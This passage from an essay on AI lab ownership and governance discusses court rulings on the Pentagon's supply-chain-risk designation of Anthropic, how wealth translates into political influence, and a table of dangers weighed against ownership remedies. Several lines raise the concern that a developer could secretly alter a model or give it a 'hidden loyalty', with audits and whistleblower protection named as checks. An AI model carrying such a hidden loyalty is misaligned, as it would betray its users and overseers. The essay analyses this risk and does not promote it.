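In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)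 reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

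The Pentagon pressured Anthropic this way without owning a share or appointing a director. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure. But Anthropic hadn't given way by late November, when Michael was still complaining about its terms. The company had plenty of civilian customers, and the ruling didn't ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. A company that sold mainly to the military would have had much less choice. Founders who couldn't lose a shareholder vote may also have found it easier to refuse.

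The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders, so it's odd for a supplier to decide which lawful military operations may use its product. But a supplier's refusal is also one of the obstacles a would-be dictator would face, and that obstacle disappears if the state can punish every company that refuses.

The judges in the majority also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work, a worry close to the one about hidden loyalties. Anthropic is a poor example of that danger because it had stated its limits openly. But a developer that can secretly change the army's software has power over the army, whoever owns the developer's shares.

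### Does money become power anyway?

People with large fortunes can influence politics even if their shares carry no votes, by funding candidates, newspapers, research institutes and lawsuits. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 American elections. At SpaceX's listing price, the shares he had already earned were worth about $700 billion, and a thousandth of that is more than twice what he spent on the elections.

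Research on how much wealth influences policy is mixed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that the views of wealthy people helped predict which ones the government adopted, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) pointed out that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of those proposals, and that the wealthy got their way on 53% of them, a small advantage. Both studies measured what ordinary rich people want, so they don't show how much influence one person with hundreds of billions of dollars can have.

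Control rights also bring political influence, because whoever runs a company directs its lobbying. Zuckerberg, for example, can choose the board that decides how Meta spends all its political money. A holder of non-voting stock who wants political influence has to spend her own money.

Spreading cash-flow rights would therefore reduce one source of political power, though less than the totals suggest. If one person owned Anthropic's $70 billion Public Benefit Fund, she could spend 1% of it, or $700 million, on a single political cause. If 340 million Americans owned it equally, 1% of each share would be about $2. Most people wouldn't bother to spend it on politics, and the rest would support opposing causes. Spreading the money would stop one owner from using it to dominate politics, which is a good reason to do it, but it wouldn't give each new owner much influence.

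Money could matter more if AI does most of the work and people can no longer gain much by going on strike. An income from shares would at least leave them less dependent on governments and employers, though they would still need laws and courts to protect it.

### What a charter can't do

A company's charter binds only that company, so some dangers need laws or checks that no shareholder can provide.

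| Danger | What ownership rules can do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive misuses the firm's AI | Let people independent of him dismiss him | Records of who uses the models, and approval by several people for dangerous uses |
| A model has a hidden loyalty | Very little | Technical audits and protection for whistleblowers |
| Rival labs stop competing | Limit one investor's votes across all of them | Competition law |
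| Every lab rushes to release first | Little, unless the labs share owners | A safety rule that covers every lab |
| A government punishes a lab for refusing it | Put people in charge who will accept the loss | Independent courts, and customers outside the government |
| Owners use their wealth to influence politics | Spread the cash-flow rights | Taxes and limits on political spending |

The Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, generally bars one person from being a director of two large competitors, but it doesn't stop a fund from owning 7% of each and voting its shares in both.

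The release race is the hardest of these problems for owners to solve. Whether Larch's owners were trustees, staff or public shareholders, they might want to give the testers four more months, but Larch would still lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. If a rule made every lab do the same tests, Larch would lose far fewer customers by waiting, and it would matter less who elected its board.
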